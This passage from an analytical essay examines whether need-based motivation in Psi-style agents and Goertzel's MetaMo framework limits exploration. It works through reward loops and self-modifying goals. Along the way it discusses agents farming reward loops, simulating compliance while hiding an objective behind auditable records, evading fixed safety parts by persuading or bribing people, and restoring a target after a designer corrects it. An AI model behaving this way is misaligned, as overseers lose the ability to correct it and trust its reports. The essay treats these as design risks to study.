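The agent now loses reward for every step it spends away from its target. When d is 0.95, the penalty is 5 per cent of the deviation per step, so the robot loses 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 in each round of scrambling and solving. Keramati and Gutkin prove from this equation that an agent that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted deviations, so it can maximise reward and still behave as a regulator. This reward is less arbitrary than it may look, because *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* arrives at the same reward from a more general problem.

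Metoyer extends the result to paths that end anywhere, and proves that the total never exceeds the starting drive. Each of Metoyer's three needs starts at 0.5, so the starting drive is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. No sequence of actions can earn more than 0.75 from these needs, even if the agent spends all its time picking up a key and dropping it again. An agent that gets a fixed bonus for every pick-up could earn reward without limit by doing this.

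Agents that plan far ahead have a d close to 1, so they lose little from a loop. If d is 0.999, an agent loses only 0.0002 by scrambling the pump, and almost any other benefit would make it worthwhile. The protection is therefore weakest for these agents.

The result also covers only loops that produce nothing useful. Yoshida and colleagues note that an agent of this kind may accept larger deviations now if they lead to smaller ones later, as the body does when it runs a fever to fight an infection. An agent might spend a confusing hour on the far side of the hill to avoid being lost there next week. This is a good reason to explore, and the agent will do so as long as it expects exploring to prevent more confusion than it causes.

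### When making a puzzle pays

The cancellation depends on a loss of certainty costing exactly as much as an equal rise earns. MicroPsi's gain and loss settings can make the two different. The papers on homeostatic reward don't deal with these settings, but their result is easy to extend. Suppose that the agent lowers its own certainty by x and restores it one step later. If it weights the loss by l, the gain by g and the delay by d, it earns

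x × (d × g − l).

For a puzzle that lowers certainty by 0.2, the results are as follows:

| Gain (g) | Loss (l) | Discount (d) | Earned per loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.95 | −0.105 |

For the agent in the third row, the total has no upper limit, even though its certainty never falls by more than 0.2 and the urge stays weak.

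The loop yields a net reward whenever g/l is greater than 1/d. When d is 0.95, a gain about 6 per cent higher than the loss is enough. A designer can avoid the problem by making the loss at least as large as the gain, but this conflicts with Bach's recipe for a curious personality, which calls for a high gain, unless the loss is equally high.

The profit also depends on how long the puzzle takes. If the solution comes k steps later, the agent multiplies the gain by d^k. With the settings in the third row, a puzzle that takes 13 steps still yields a small profit, but one that takes 14 steps yields a loss. An agent that exploits this loop would prefer quick, easy puzzles. It might scramble and unscramble the same pump indefinitely, which would pose little threat to the rest of the island.

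Solving a puzzle also raises competence, which complicates matters. The agent in the second row loses 0.01 on each loop. If the solution also raises its competence by 0.05, and competence has the same gain of 1, the agent receives another 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, which more than offsets the loss. But once competence reaches its target, the agent loses 0.01 per loop again and stops. Dörner's bored steam engine behaves the same way, as a regulator should.

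Exploration may be harder to bound under Bach's other explanation, that the agent is attracted by the reward it expects. Keramati and Gutkin face a similar problem in explaining why animals overeat very tasty food. They add a fixed bonus T to the reward for such food, whether or not the animal is hungry. Their simulated animal then eats past its target but still stops, because too much food also counts as a deviation. If the drive is the square of the distance from the target and each meal adds K, the animal behaves as if its target were T/(2K) higher.

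The same bonus for solving puzzles could have a much larger effect in the later MicroPsi equations, where the target for certainty is also its maximum, so no surplus can build up to cancel the bonus. An agent whose certainty tank is already full would still receive T for every puzzle it solved. OpenPsi's target range is safer in this respect, provided that the range has an upper end that the agent can exceed.

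### Is certainty enough like hunger?

Keramati and Gutkin limit their theory to rewards that the body has a system to regulate. They say it doesn't yet cover reward from novelty, and they call extending it a key challenge. Yoshida and colleagues likewise treat curiosity rewards, which an agent receives for unexplored states or prediction errors, as a separate, complementary tool that can help a homeostatic agent explore. The proof therefore doesn't show whether curiosity in general is bounded. It applies to the certainty urge only if the designer makes certainty a variable with a target and bases the agent's reward on changes in the distance from that target.

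MicroPsi gives certainty a level and a target, so the mathematics can apply to it. But *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* stresses that the targets in a homeostatic agent aren't arbitrary, because the agent's survival and functioning depend on them. An animal that gets too hot will die. The right level of certainty is much less obvious, and an agent could function well at many levels, so the designer has to choose a target with little guidance from what the agent needs to survive.

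Certainty is also harder to measure. Animals must estimate how much a food will help them before digesting it, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals like saccharin because its sweetness makes them overestimate its value. Their proof holds only if such estimates are right on average. An agent must similarly estimate its own certainty. If some kinds of puzzle regularly seem more informative than they are, it will keep coming back to them, as an animal does to saccharin. The opposite error would make it stop too early, for example if it accepted a wrong explanation of the pump and felt certain.

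### Decay and moving targets

So far the agent has had to create its own deviations, but decay causes them without any action by the agent. *Computational Concept of the Psyche* (Kolonin and Krykov, 2026), which proposes a need-based design for general intelligence, says that a goal is complete once the agent achieves it, whereas the agent must satisfy a need repeatedly.

Decay doesn't break the proof, because a rise in the drive counts against the agent whatever caused it. With decay, though, the agent has to act to avoid a loss. The total reward of Metoyer's agent is still capped at 0.75, but if the agent did nothing, all three needs would eventually rise to their maximum of 1. The drive would rise from 0.75 to 3, and the agent's undiscounted total would be −2.25.

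A designer might choose not to penalize the slow decay of certainty, and reward only its restoration. With a leak of 0.01 per step and a gain of 1, the agent could then collect up to 0.01 of reward per step, or 10,000 over a million steps. This total grows for as long as the agent runs, but the agent can only restore what has leaked out. It would therefore have no reason to explore faster than the leak requires, unless it could also lower its own certainty for a smaller penalty than the reward for restoring it.

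When needs grow back quickly, it can make sense to repeat an action that would otherwise be pointless. Metoyer compared several routes through 200 versions of a small maze in which the agent must pick up a key. When the needs grew at the fastest rate, the best of these routes in 199 versions involved dropping the key once and picking it up again, because the need had grown back. Repeating this endlessly wasn't worthwhile, although the learning agents in this maze did it more often the faster their needs grew.

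A full tank doesn't guarantee rest either, because a good regulator acts before a shortage appears. Keramati and Gutkin describe animals that received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same signal. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the signal came without the alcohol and the animals became warmer than normal, evidently because they had learnt to heat up in advance. Kolonin and Krykov build this foresight into their design by having an agent with no current needs look for something to do that will help meet future ones. An agent that can foresee future uncertainty might therefore explore even when its certainty tank is full.

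Cai and colleagues also allow a demand's target range to vary over time or change as the system develops. This is reasonable, since a level of novelty that suits a new agent may bore an experienced one. But Keramati and Gutkin suggest that a target that adapts to experience could explain why drug users develop tolerance. Yoshida and colleagues describe a later model of cocaine addiction in which the target is adjustable and the simulated user takes more and more. If an agent's target range for novelty rises each time it gets used to a new level, the agent could always be close to satisfied and still need more novelty every year. A designer who wants a lasting limit on the urge would also have to limit how far the range can rise.

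### Which kind of bound this secures

The argument is strongest for the urge signal, because the later MicroPsi equations cap it whatever the agent does. The cap doesn't depend on gain, loss or discounting.

The agent has no reason to create uncertainty for its own sake if losses weigh at least as much as gains, puzzles carry no fixed bonus and the target stays constant. It still explores to make up for decay, deal with surprises and prepare for later needs, so the argument supports pauses in activity rather than permanent rest. If these conditions aren't met, even an agent in a completely familiar place may never stop exploring.

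The argument doesn't limit how much the agent changes its environment. Two robots could have certainty that rises and falls in exactly the same way, even if one stays in a small valley it knows well and the other flattens the island and paves it over so that nothing unexpected can grow there. Their drives are equal at every step, so their rewards are equal too. A designer who wants the robot to prefer the valley has to add something else, such as an aim to use less energy, which Kolonin and Krykov include in their design.

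## The case that the urges reopen unlimited exploration

On this argument, exploration could be unlimited even though the urges have a ceiling, because the agent has to keep its certainty and competence high. It has to keep finding unfamiliar things if familiar ones satisfy it less and less, and harder tasks if practice makes its current ones easy.

### The steps of the argument

1. The needs for certainty and competence decay, so the agent has to keep satisfying them.
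2. Once the agent understands something, the same thing satisfies it less the next time.
3. The agent must therefore keep finding new things to understand.
4. Competence comes largely from reducing uncertainty, and the agent does best with problems of medium difficulty.
5. Practice makes the agent more able, so a problem of medium difficulty turns into an easy one.
6. The agent must therefore keep finding harder problems.

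Steps 1 and 4 come from Bach. Because he measures difficulty relative to the agent's current abilities, step 5 adds only the assumption that those abilities grow, which is safe for an agent that learns.

Step 2 is the main addition to Bach's theory. It assumes habituation, the weakening of a response with repetition, and Bach gives no rule for this. He comes closest in the 2011 paper, where he mentions cognitive needs that direct agents towards "the avoidance of needless repetition". But the paper's list of events that raise certainty suggests the opposite. An agent that followed the list literally could meet its need for certainty by correctly predicting each sunrise, and the first half of the argument would fail at step 2.

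But a programmer would have a good reason to add habituation. Without it, the agent could keep its certainty full by sitting in front of a clock and predicting each tick.

### Twenty-five new kinds

Suppose that the island robot's certainty decays by 0.01 per step, and that examining a new kind of object restores 0.2. Each further look at an object of the same kind restores half as much as the look before: 0.1, then 0.05, and so on. However often the robot looks, one kind can never give it more than

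0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + … = 0.4.

That is enough to offset 40 steps of decay, so the robot uses up at least 25 kinds every 1,000 steps. In practice it would use more, because the fifth look restores only 0.0125, hardly more than one step's decay. It needs about 33 kinds per 1,000 steps if it looks at each kind twice, and 50 if it looks only once.

The urge can stay weak as long as the robot finds each new kind promptly, even though the territory it has explored keeps growing without limit.

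However, the growth is linear. The robot needs 25 kinds every 1,000 steps, or 250 in 10,000 steps. If it needed 25 in the first 1,000 steps and that number doubled every 1,000 steps, it would need 25,575 in total. If the kinds are spread evenly over flat ground and the robot works outwards from home, the area it has covered grows in proportion to time, so it takes four times as long to get twice as far. The trips from the depot to the edge also get longer, so the fuel tank will eventually limit how far the robot can go unless it finds other depots on the way.

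The figure of 25 depends heavily on how quickly the repeats fade. If each look restores nine tenths as much as the one before, each kind restores 2 in total and the robot needs only five new kinds per 1,000 steps. If the repeats never fade below 0.02, the robot needs no new kinds, because looking at one familiar object every other step would be enough indefinitely.

Habituation may also wear off. If a kind becomes fully interesting again 1,000 steps after the robot has exhausted it, the robot can cycle through about 25 kinds indefinitely, because the first recovers soon after the robot exhausts the last. If recovery takes 10,000 steps, the robot needs about 250 kinds. For any given recovery time, the number of kinds it needs is fixed, so its exploration has a limit as long as old kinds recover at all.

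Dörner's steam engine would have this kind of recovery because it forgets places it hasn't visited for a long time. An agent that never forgets anything it has learnt would have no such reason to find an old pump interesting again, so its designer would have to add the recovery.

Another reply is that most unknown things don't matter to the robot. With Bach's relevance weighting, it can pass thousands of unfamiliar pebbles without becoming less certain. This prevents the pebbles from draining its certainty tank, but the tank still leaks over time, and the papers don't specify whether the weighting also applies to the satisfaction the robot gets from understanding something. If it doesn't, understanding a pebble satisfies the robot as much as understanding a pump, and it can find its 25 kinds of object on the nearest beach.

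If it does, the weighting could send the robot further away. With a weight of one twentieth, each kind of pebble is worth a total of 0.02, enough for two steps. Every 1,000 steps, the robot would have to examine 500 kinds of pebble or travel until it found 25 kinds of object that mattered.

### Why the problems get harder

There is a simple way to get Bach's preference for medium difficulty. Let a success raise competence by more the less likely it was, say in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the agent's chance of succeeding. Ignoring failures, the average gain per attempt is then

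p × (1 − p).

When the robot can open a lock half the time, it gains 0.25 per attempt. After a month of practice it opens the lock nine times out of ten, and the gain falls to 0.09 per attempt, so it would need almost three times as many attempts to offset the same decay. Switching to a harder lock that it opens half the time brings the gain back to 0.25, until practice makes that lock easy too.

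In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues found a similar progression in a real robot programmed to maximize its learning progress. The robot concentrated on situations that were neither too predictable nor too unpredictable, and its activities became more complex though no one had planned the sequence. This is good evidence that the right level of difficulty rises as a robot learns, but weaker evidence about Psi agents, because the robot had no target level of progress at which it could stop.

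Harder problems don't have to take up more space, since an agent could work through increasingly difficult chess problems without leaving the room. Problems also stop getting harder for an agent once its ability levels off. If the robot's arm is too clumsy ever to open the lock more than half the time, the lock remains a medium problem for good, and the robot can keep returning to it. An agent is unlikely to run out of skills to learn before its ability levels off. Oudeyer, Baranes and Kaplan describe the set of skills an agent could learn as infinite, and say it can learn only a small part of them in a lifetime.

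Bach's own measure of general competence, the floating average, further weakens the argument. An agent that always works on medium problems averages about 0.5, while one that sticks to easy problems averages close to 1, so the simple average rewards easy tasks. The preference for medium difficulty needs something extra, such as the larger credit for unlikely successes in the lock example.

### Three things "competence" can mean

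Deterding and colleagues found much the same conflict in Self-Determination Theory when they tried to turn its idea of competence into computer models. They distinguished three meanings of competence in the theory's main texts and questionnaires. Effectance is noticing that one's actions have effects, intended or not. Task performance is doing well at something one meant to do. Capacity growth is noticing that one's skills have increased. A person can have one without the others. People who play extremely difficult video games, for example, may fail repeatedly and still enjoy the feeling of getting better.

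In a small mathematical model, the task a person should choose depends on how competence is defined. If competence means task performance, the satisfaction from an attempt equals its score, from 0 to 1. The easiest task is then always the most satisfying, so the person has no reason to leave it. If competence means capacity growth, satisfaction equals the improvement since the previous attempt. A fully mastered task then gives no satisfaction, and the best choice is the hardest task the person can still learn.

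The model also predicts when a person will switch tasks. If its learning curve is applied to the gap between a person's score and a perfect score, someone who starts at 0.1 improves by about 0.09 on the second attempt. By the tenth attempt, the improvement has fallen to 0.047. The same person would improve slightly more, by about 0.05, on a new task where they would start at 0.5, so they switch to that task.

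The evidence on people supports both meanings. People report feeling more competent the easier the task is, which fits task performance. But when free to choose, they often pick very hard tasks and persist at them, which fits capacity growth. Deterding and colleagues suggest that the usual questionnaires mostly measure task performance, which would explain the mismatch. They also say that Self-Determination Theory is unclear about the best level of difficulty. One book on the theory says that motivated people prefer odds of success below 50 per cent, while a later one says that people should succeed at the vast majority of their tasks. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025), which uses computational models to define the need more precisely, calls for testing such models in both humans and machines.

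Psi theory contains all three meanings, and they lead to different behavior once the agent has mastered everything around it:

| Meaning | Example in Psi theory | What the agent does when it has mastered its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Effectance | Throwing a teacup at the wall | Stays, unless the effects have to be new |
| Task performance | The floating average of successes and failures | Stays and repeats easy tasks |
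| Capacity growth | Acquiring a skill, which satisfies competence in later versions of MicroPsi | Looks for something harder |

Steps 4 to 6 work only if capacity grows, or at least if easy successes earn little credit. A designer could keep the competence urge satisfied in a familiar place by defining it in terms of task performance alone, but the agent would then avoid anything difficult and so learn little.

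### An older dispute about drives

Long before anyone built a Psi agent, psychologists disagreed about whether curiosity could be satisfied. According to the textbook page *competence motivation*, the leading account of motivation in the late 1930s and the 1940s was Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory. Hull held that all motivation comes from the effort to reduce uncomfortable states such as hunger and thirst. Ellis (2008), in *Non-consummatory Motivations*, explains that in theories of this kind, animals learn to value other rewards by associating them with food, drink and the like. On this view, a rat explores because exploring has led to food, and it should eventually stop if it has a secure supply of everything it needs.

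Sigmund Freud had already seen a difficulty with this. According to Ellis, Freud noticed that an organism motivated only by its needs for energy would have no reason to do anything once it had met them. That is a fair description of a Psi agent with full tanks and no decay, but a poor one of a cat, which can stay active when well fed.

In the 1950s some psychologists tried to repair the theory by adding more drives. Montgomery proposed a drive to explore, and Harlow proposed a drive to manipulate objects (Oudeyer and Kaplan, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*). Psi theory does much the same when it lists certainty and competence next to fuel and water.

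Robert White rejected this repair in *Motivation reconsidered* (1959), which introduced competence as a motive of its own kind. He argued that exploration doesn't follow the pattern of hunger, because it isn't a response to a bodily disturbance that the animal then corrects. This objection also applies to MicroPsi, since Bach models the need for certainty on the physical needs.

But White thought that the motive to explore a particular thing subsides once a situation "no longer presents new possibilities", in a passage that Deterding and colleagues quote. Exploring a room ends only the interest in that room, whereas a meal ends hunger for any food for a while. This is very close to step 2. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, the founders of Self-Determination Theory, similarly remarked that people play with a new skill for a time but soon get bored if they merely repeat it. So the premise missing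 from Bach's papers has some support in human psychology, although these observations are general and don't establish how fast interest fades or whether it comes back.

Other psychologists of the period thought that people act to reduce uncertainty, which is nearly Bach's definition of the certainty urge. Critics replied that people also deliberately increase it. Daniel Berlyne answered that the most rewarding situations have an intermediate level of novelty. He also observed that novelty, surprise and ambiguity all depend on comparing what one perceives with something else, such as what one expected.

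If novelty depends on what an agent already expects, as Berlyne says, then learning reduces it, and a place of intermediate novelty eventually becomes familiar. This supports the case for unlimited exploration. Berlyne's other point, the preference for intermediate novelty, suggests that exploration will be slower, because the agent works outwards from the edge of what it knows instead of rushing into the strangest place it can find. The robot in the 25-kinds example explores this way.

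### Homeostatic or heterostatic?

Oudeyer and Kaplan's *What is intrinsic motivation?* (2007) brought this dispute into robotics with a typology of the ways to program curiosity. Yu, Chang and Kanai's *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (2019) summarises one of its main divisions. An agent can satiate a homeostatic motivation, which brings it back to an equilibrium, whereas a heterostatic motivation keeps pushing it out of its habitual states.

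Each urge in Psi theory has a target and stops when the agent reaches it. This makes the urges homeostatic in an agent that gets full satisfaction from predicting familiar events. If the agent lastingly habituates to familiar events, only its internal state is homeostatic. Its certainty keeps returning to the same level, but the agent must keep leaving familiar places to achieve this, so its behavior is heterostatic. If the agent seeks new uncertainties even when its certainty is at the target, because it expects a reward from resolving them, the urge itself is heterostatic too.

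Yu and colleagues built an agent that deliberately combines homeostatic and heterostatic motivation, and they explain it with a game of catch. The catcher tries to predict where the next ball will go and is rewarded when its predictions improve. Once it can predict a type of throw, that throw becomes boring and stops earning rewards, so the thrower has to invent a new one. In the agent, one learning process acts as the thrower and another as the catcher. The catcher's boredom is the homeostatic part, and the search for new throws is the heterostatic part.

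Yu and colleagues found in tests that agents with boredom consistently learnt better models of their surroundings than other curious agents did. They argue that an agent without boredom would keep pursuing the same few interesting outcomes. This makes step 2 more likely to hold in real systems, because engineers who want an agent to learn well have a practical reason to include habituation, even though Bach's papers don't require it.

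But boredom doesn't have to lead to exploration. Yu and colleagues point out that an agent that no longer learns anything new from its actions could simply stop acting, which would save energy. They chose to make their agent look for new outcomes instead. A designer could make a Psi agent rest, but the rest would last only if the agent's certainty and competence didn't decay.

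## The case for open-ended growth within limits

Goertzel and his colleagues want an intelligent agent to keep growing rather than settle down, but with limits on how it grows. The project page *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)* describes the purpose of their MetaMo framework as stability, adaptability and ethical alignment in "open-ended intelligent systems".

### Why anyone would want endless growth

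Goertzel's reasons come from David (Weaver) Weinbaum's doctoral thesis on open-ended intelligence. In *Open-Ended Motivations*, Goertzel summarizes open-ended intelligence as the ability, in unpredictable situations and with limited resources, to survive as a distinct individual (individuation) and to become something beyond what one currently is (self-transcendence). By this definition, an agent that stayed in a comfortable equilibrium would have only half of what intelligence requires.

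The definition also excludes a machine that would cover the universe with paperclips. Such a machine would destroy itself as an individual, so Goertzel would class it as "a rogue physical process analogous to an atom bomb" and not as a general intelligence. He grants that it may be possible, and it would be equally dangerous under either label.

Goertzel accepts that nobody can generally predict which goals a system with open-ended growth will seem to have after its next transformation, although an observer can often tell in hindsight which goals it was pursuing. A designer who wants limits therefore can't rely on knowing the later goals and has to limit something else, such as how fast the system's motives change.

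### Two overgoals

MetaMo takes this approach. Lian and Goertzel described it in a 2025 conference paper, and Mikeda and Goertzel build on it in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*. The agent's motivational state consists of its goals and a set of "modulators" that control how it thinks, including how fast it works, how much detail it considers and how firmly it sticks to its current goal. In each cycle, the agent works out what the situation means for its motives and then decides what to do.

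Mikeda and Goertzel place two overgoals, individuation and self-transcendence, above the ordinary goals. Individuation includes respect for safety limits. They want a lasting tension between the two overgoals. They expect an agent with only individuation to become rigid and eventually useless, and one with only self-transcendence to become reckless and eventually incoherent.

If the island robot has mapped its whole valley, transcendence makes it more willing to cross the hill, and individuation makes it check its fuel and go only a short way at first. In Bach's design, the robot would cross only if an unmet need drove it to. Mikeda and Goertzel don't specify a level at which transcendence is satisfied.

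### A research assistant that asks first

The ordinary needs do have target bands, as OpenPsi's original demands did. Besides competence and uncertainty reduction, they include needs suited to a conversational agent, such as good relations with the user and staying within legitimate bounds. Mikeda and Goertzel reject maximising any of them, and give the example of an agent that tries to maximise nurturing forever "like some pathological caretaker".

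One of the two example agents, ResearchAgent, can search literature, fetch data and check proofs. It puts more weight on competence, uncertainty reduction and curiosity than the other, CompanionAgent, which guides people through meditation. Suppose a user asks ResearchAgent to summarise the literature on how sleep consolidates memory. The request is so broad that the agent's need to reduce uncertainty rises sharply. It asks the user to narrow the question rather than searching at once, because this serves uncertainty reduction, competence and legitimacy together. Asking early can avoid wasting time and resources on a search in the wrong direction.

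So a strong certainty urge doesn't have to produce much activity. But in this case, the user had the missing information. If the agent were trying to learn why sleep consolidates memory, no user could tell it, and it would have to use tools that take more resources.

The agent chooses between actions by giving each one a score:

score = sum over goals of [weight × average benefit × (1 − objection)].

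The average is a geometric mean, so an action that fails completely on one consideration scores zero for that goal. If a goal has several objections, the agent multiplies by one such factor for each. Mikeda and Goertzel say these factors let strong objections, especially about safety or legitimacy, act like vetoes.

The formula doesn't quite let an objection veto an action, because each objection affects only one goal's share of the score. Suppose that competence, curiosity and legitimacy each have a weight of 1, and that a risky search has a benefit of 0.9 for each. A total objection under legitimacy removes that goal's 0.9 and leaves a score of 1.8. A harmless action with a benefit of 0.5 for each goal scores 1.5, so the agent still picks the risky search. To create a veto, the designer would have to apply the objection to the whole score.

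It is also unclear whether the agent stops exploring once its needs are met. It blends a fast choice, based on its most pressing need, with a slower choice based on the scores. A satisfied agent has weak urges, so it relies more on the scores. But the scoring formula has no term for how far each need is from its target. Unless the weights or benefits shrink as the needs are met, ResearchAgent will keep favouring actions that satisfy its curiosity. CompanionAgent can choose to stay silent, but the actions listed for ResearchAgent include no equivalent.

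### A limit on speed

At the end of each cycle, MetaMo moves the agent only part of the way towards the motivational state that the latest events call for. If x is the current state and x* is the state called for, the rule is

new x = (1 − α) × x + α × x*,

where

α = α₀ × (1 − individuation) + β₀ × transcendence.

The constants α₀ and β₀ are for the designer to set, and the program keeps α between 0 and 1.

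Suppose both constants are 0.4. A cautious agent with individuation at 0.8 and transcendence at 0.2 has an α of 0.16, and an adventurous agent with those values swapped has an α of 0.64. If curiosity starts at 0.3 and events raise its target to 0.9, it reaches about 0.40 after one cycle in the cautious agent and about 0.68 in the adventurous one.

This keeps the agent from overreacting to a single exciting discovery, but it protects less against constant excitement. If events keep warranting a value of 0.9, even the cautious agent reaches about 0.80 after ten cycles and continues to rise.

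### What the stability condition guarantees

MetaMo's main mathematical requirement concerns two possible motivational states, x and y. If F stands for one full cycle and d for the distance between two states, the condition is

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) + ε,

where c is less than 1 and ε is a small allowance for error. Mathematicians call a rule that always shrinks distances in this way a contraction (strictly, ε would have to be zero).

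Take two copies of an agent, one cautious and one adventurous, that start at a distance of 1 and then meet the same events. If c is 0.8 and ε is 0.05, they are at most 0.85 apart after one cycle, 0.73 after two and about 0.33 after ten. In the long run, the upper limit on the distance approaches

ε / (1 − c) = 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25.

An odd mood or a small disturbance therefore can't grow into a completely different personality. However, the strength of this guarantee depends on the numbers, and Mikeda and Goertzel don't give any. If c were 0.99, the limit would be 5, which would rule nothing out if two states can never be more than 1 apart.

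The condition also does not determine where the two copies end up. Suppose each cycle multiplies an agent's curiosity by 0.8 and adds 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. Copies that start at 0.2 and 0.6 move to 0.36 and 0.68. The gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.32, as the condition requires, but both copies are approaching the maximum of 1.

The condition also doesn't limit what the agent does in the world. The robot that uses up 25 new kinds of object every 1,000 steps would have used up 25,000 kinds after a million steps, but its motives could be exactly the same as at the start. The state in MetaMo's condition consists of goals and modulators, so it doesn't record how much land the robot has covered or how many machines it has taken apart.

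Mikeda and Goertzel add the agent's memory to the state. If the distance includes memory, the condition requires two copies with different pasts to end up remembering nearly the same things, which is hard to combine with open-ended learning. If the distance leaves memory out, the copies' different memories could make their motives diverge again.

### What is still unfinished

Mikeda and Goertzel say they haven't completed the mathematical link between their scoring rule and the stability condition, so it is an open question whether an agent that uses the rule would satisfy the condition. The blending rule alone can't guarantee this. If the target states of two copies differed by twice as much as their current states, the difference would still grow by 16 per cent per cycle with an α of 0.16.

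They also describe their design as a synthesis with partial formalisation, not as a complete, implemented system. SingularityNET, which Goertzel runs, has published some code as the *MetaMo Prototype*. In it, a language model rates each request for qualities such as urgency and ambiguity, and the program then scores actions such as answering, clarifying, searching and verifying. A test script replays prepared conversations so that developers can look for oscillations and drift in the agent's motives. The prototype only simulates searches and verifications, so these tests can't measure how much a curious agent would search with real tools.

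Mikeda and Goertzel themselves raise a deeper worry, that an agent could learn to simulate compliance while pursuing a hidden objective. They propose keeping auditable records of the agent's motives and actions. This would help if the recorded motives are the ones that determine what the agent does. But a language model helps suggest the candidate actions, and a preference hidden inside it could affect which actions are scored at all, while the recorded motives would still look normal.

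### If the agent can change its own targets

In Mikeda and Goertzel's equations, the targets are constants. After each action the agent updates its memory, habits and need levels, but Mikeda and Goertzel don't mention it updating the targets. Goertzel nevertheless expects advanced systems to rewrite their own goals, and such a system could raise its novelty target each time it met it.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* proposes a fast loop that keeps an agent's goal within a stable region, and a slow loop that redraws the region if the agent keeps leaving it. Redrawing the region makes sense when the original task description was poor. But applied to a need for novelty, the same rule could widen an agent's range because the agent kept exceeding it.

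The obvious precaution is to restrict what the agent can change. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes an agent that can't change its top layer of safety goals. It may adopt a new subgoal without asking only if the subgoal stays within approved bounds, adds no permissions, has a measurable result and a limit on time or budget, and is reversible. When idle, it may tidy its memory or replay failed tasks, within its budget. Unlike MetaMo's stability condition, these rules directly restrict what the agent may use.

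*Hyperagents* (2026) describes self-modifying programs that explore in an open-ended way. In the main experiments, the programs can't modify the mechanism that selects which versions to build on. The researchers kept it fixed to isolate the effects of self-modification, but they also report early attempts to let the system improve it.

Goertzel (2024) argues in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* that fixed parts won't work in systems at or above human level, because the adaptable parts would often find ways around them and the system could persuade or bribe someone to change them. Muehlhauser made much the same objection to hard-wired rules in his 2012 debate with Goertzel.

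Goertzel would instead give the system a metagoal, which is a goal about how its goals may change. In the stricter version, each change must be at most c times the size of the last, where c is less than 1. If the first change is 0.1 and c is 0.8, the changes add up to at most 0.1 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. In practice, he expects random disturbances to keep small changes going indefinitely.

The looser version only limits how much the goals change in a given period. Suppose the robot may raise its target by one new kind of object per 1,000 steps each day. In a year, the robot could raise it from 25 to 390 without breaking the rule. Goertzel accepts such outcomes and writes that the goals "may evolve radically and unpredictably over time".

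Some changes can't be made gradually. Goertzel, in *Evolving Deeply Ethical and Joyously Conscious AGI systems*, imagines an AI that guides the world economy and must choose whether to upgrade its intelligence in a single step. The upgrade carries a 2 per cent risk of destabilising it, and waiting carries a comparable risk that terrorists will destroy it. A speed limit would rule out the upgrade unless it included an exception.

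One version of the argument in Goertzel's 2024 proposal depends on the system staying within a bounded region of possible states. To explain why it might, Goertzel supposes that its hardware has limited processors and energy. Because the argument assumes a limit on resources, it can't also be evidence that the system will respect one.

The other detail is an exception to the limits. Goertzel suggests that a system could set aside both versions of the metagoal and turn to "more adventurous self-modification" if its survival or growth seemed infeasible under them. A robot that had learnt everything in its permitted area might well conclude that it could no longer grow within the limits. The limits on its goals would then lapse when its drive to explore conflicted with them most.

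In the more recent *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel looks for a limit on the total drift. He proposes that a system should store each important goal in many connected places, so that it can rebuild the goal after damage, and that a checkpoint should examine every deliberate change. Suppose each change, together with any accidental damage, moves the system 3 points from its goals, and it can repair up to 4 points before the next change. The drift then never exceeds 3. If it can repair only 2, the drift grows by a point each round and reaches 1,000 after 1,000 rounds, though no single change looks alarming. If the robot's target of 25 kinds were protected this way and repair kept pace with the drift, the target couldn't creep up to 390.

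The same protection could preserve a bad target. As a reader pointed out in a comment on the essay, the checkpoint compares the size of a change with the system's capacity for repair, but doesn't test whether the change is good. If a designer set the robot's novelty target too high and later lowered it, the robot might treat the correction as damage and restore the old target.

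## Whether there is always more to learn

A robot can learn everything in its permitted area only if there is a limited amount to learn there. An agent that needs a steady supply of new things can stay in a small area if the area keeps supplying them, but if every area eventually runs out, the agent must move on or go without. Whether an area runs out depends largely on what counts as learning, which researchers who build curious machines measure in four main ways.

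### Four rewards for curiosity

Each measure serves as an intrinsic reward, meaning one that the agent computes from its own learning and not from an outside task. The simplest is prediction error. If p is the probability that the agent gave to an event before it happened, the reward is

−log₂ p.

The surprise of an event is 0 bits if the agent was sure it would happen, 1 bit if the agent gave it a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits if the agent gave it a probability of 1/8.

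Learning progress is the fall in that error:

average error before − average error now.

If the robot's average error about when the depot opens falls from 3 bits to 1 bit, it gets a reward of 2. It gets no further reward while the error stays at 1 bit.

Information gain depends on the agent's beliefs. The agent has a list of hypotheses, and an observation changes the probability of each hypothesis h from p(h) to q(h). The reward is

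sum over h of q(h) × log₂ [q(h) / p(h)].

If the robot has four equally likely explanations of a noise and a look behind the shed leaves only one, it gains 2 bits.

Compression progress assumes that the agent stores everything it has observed in as few bits as it can. The total length L is the length of its model of the world plus the bits it needs to rebuild the data with the model's help. The reward is

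L before − L now.

Suppose the robot's record of the tides takes up 10,000 bits. It then discovers a formula that takes 200 bits, plus 1,000 bits for small corrections, so it earns a reward of 8,800, the number of bits saved.

| Reward | When it falls to zero | What the agent earns from pure static |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | When the agent predicts everything perfectly | A steady reward for ever |
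| Learning progress | When its predictions stop improving | Nothing |
| Information gain | When its beliefs stop changing | Nothing, once it knows the static is random |
| Compression progress | When it finds no shorter description | Nothing |

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) note in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that the last three overlap a good deal, though none contains the others. All three fade once the agent can learn nothing more from an object.

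However, the four rewards fade because the agent has nothing left to learn, not because it is satisfied. In *Specific Machine Curiosity*, Ady (2023) lists "cessation when satisfied" among five useful properties that researchers had not yet explored well in machines, and builds a proof-of-concept agent that has it. Psi needs have this property by design, so none of the four rewards quite matches the certainty urge.

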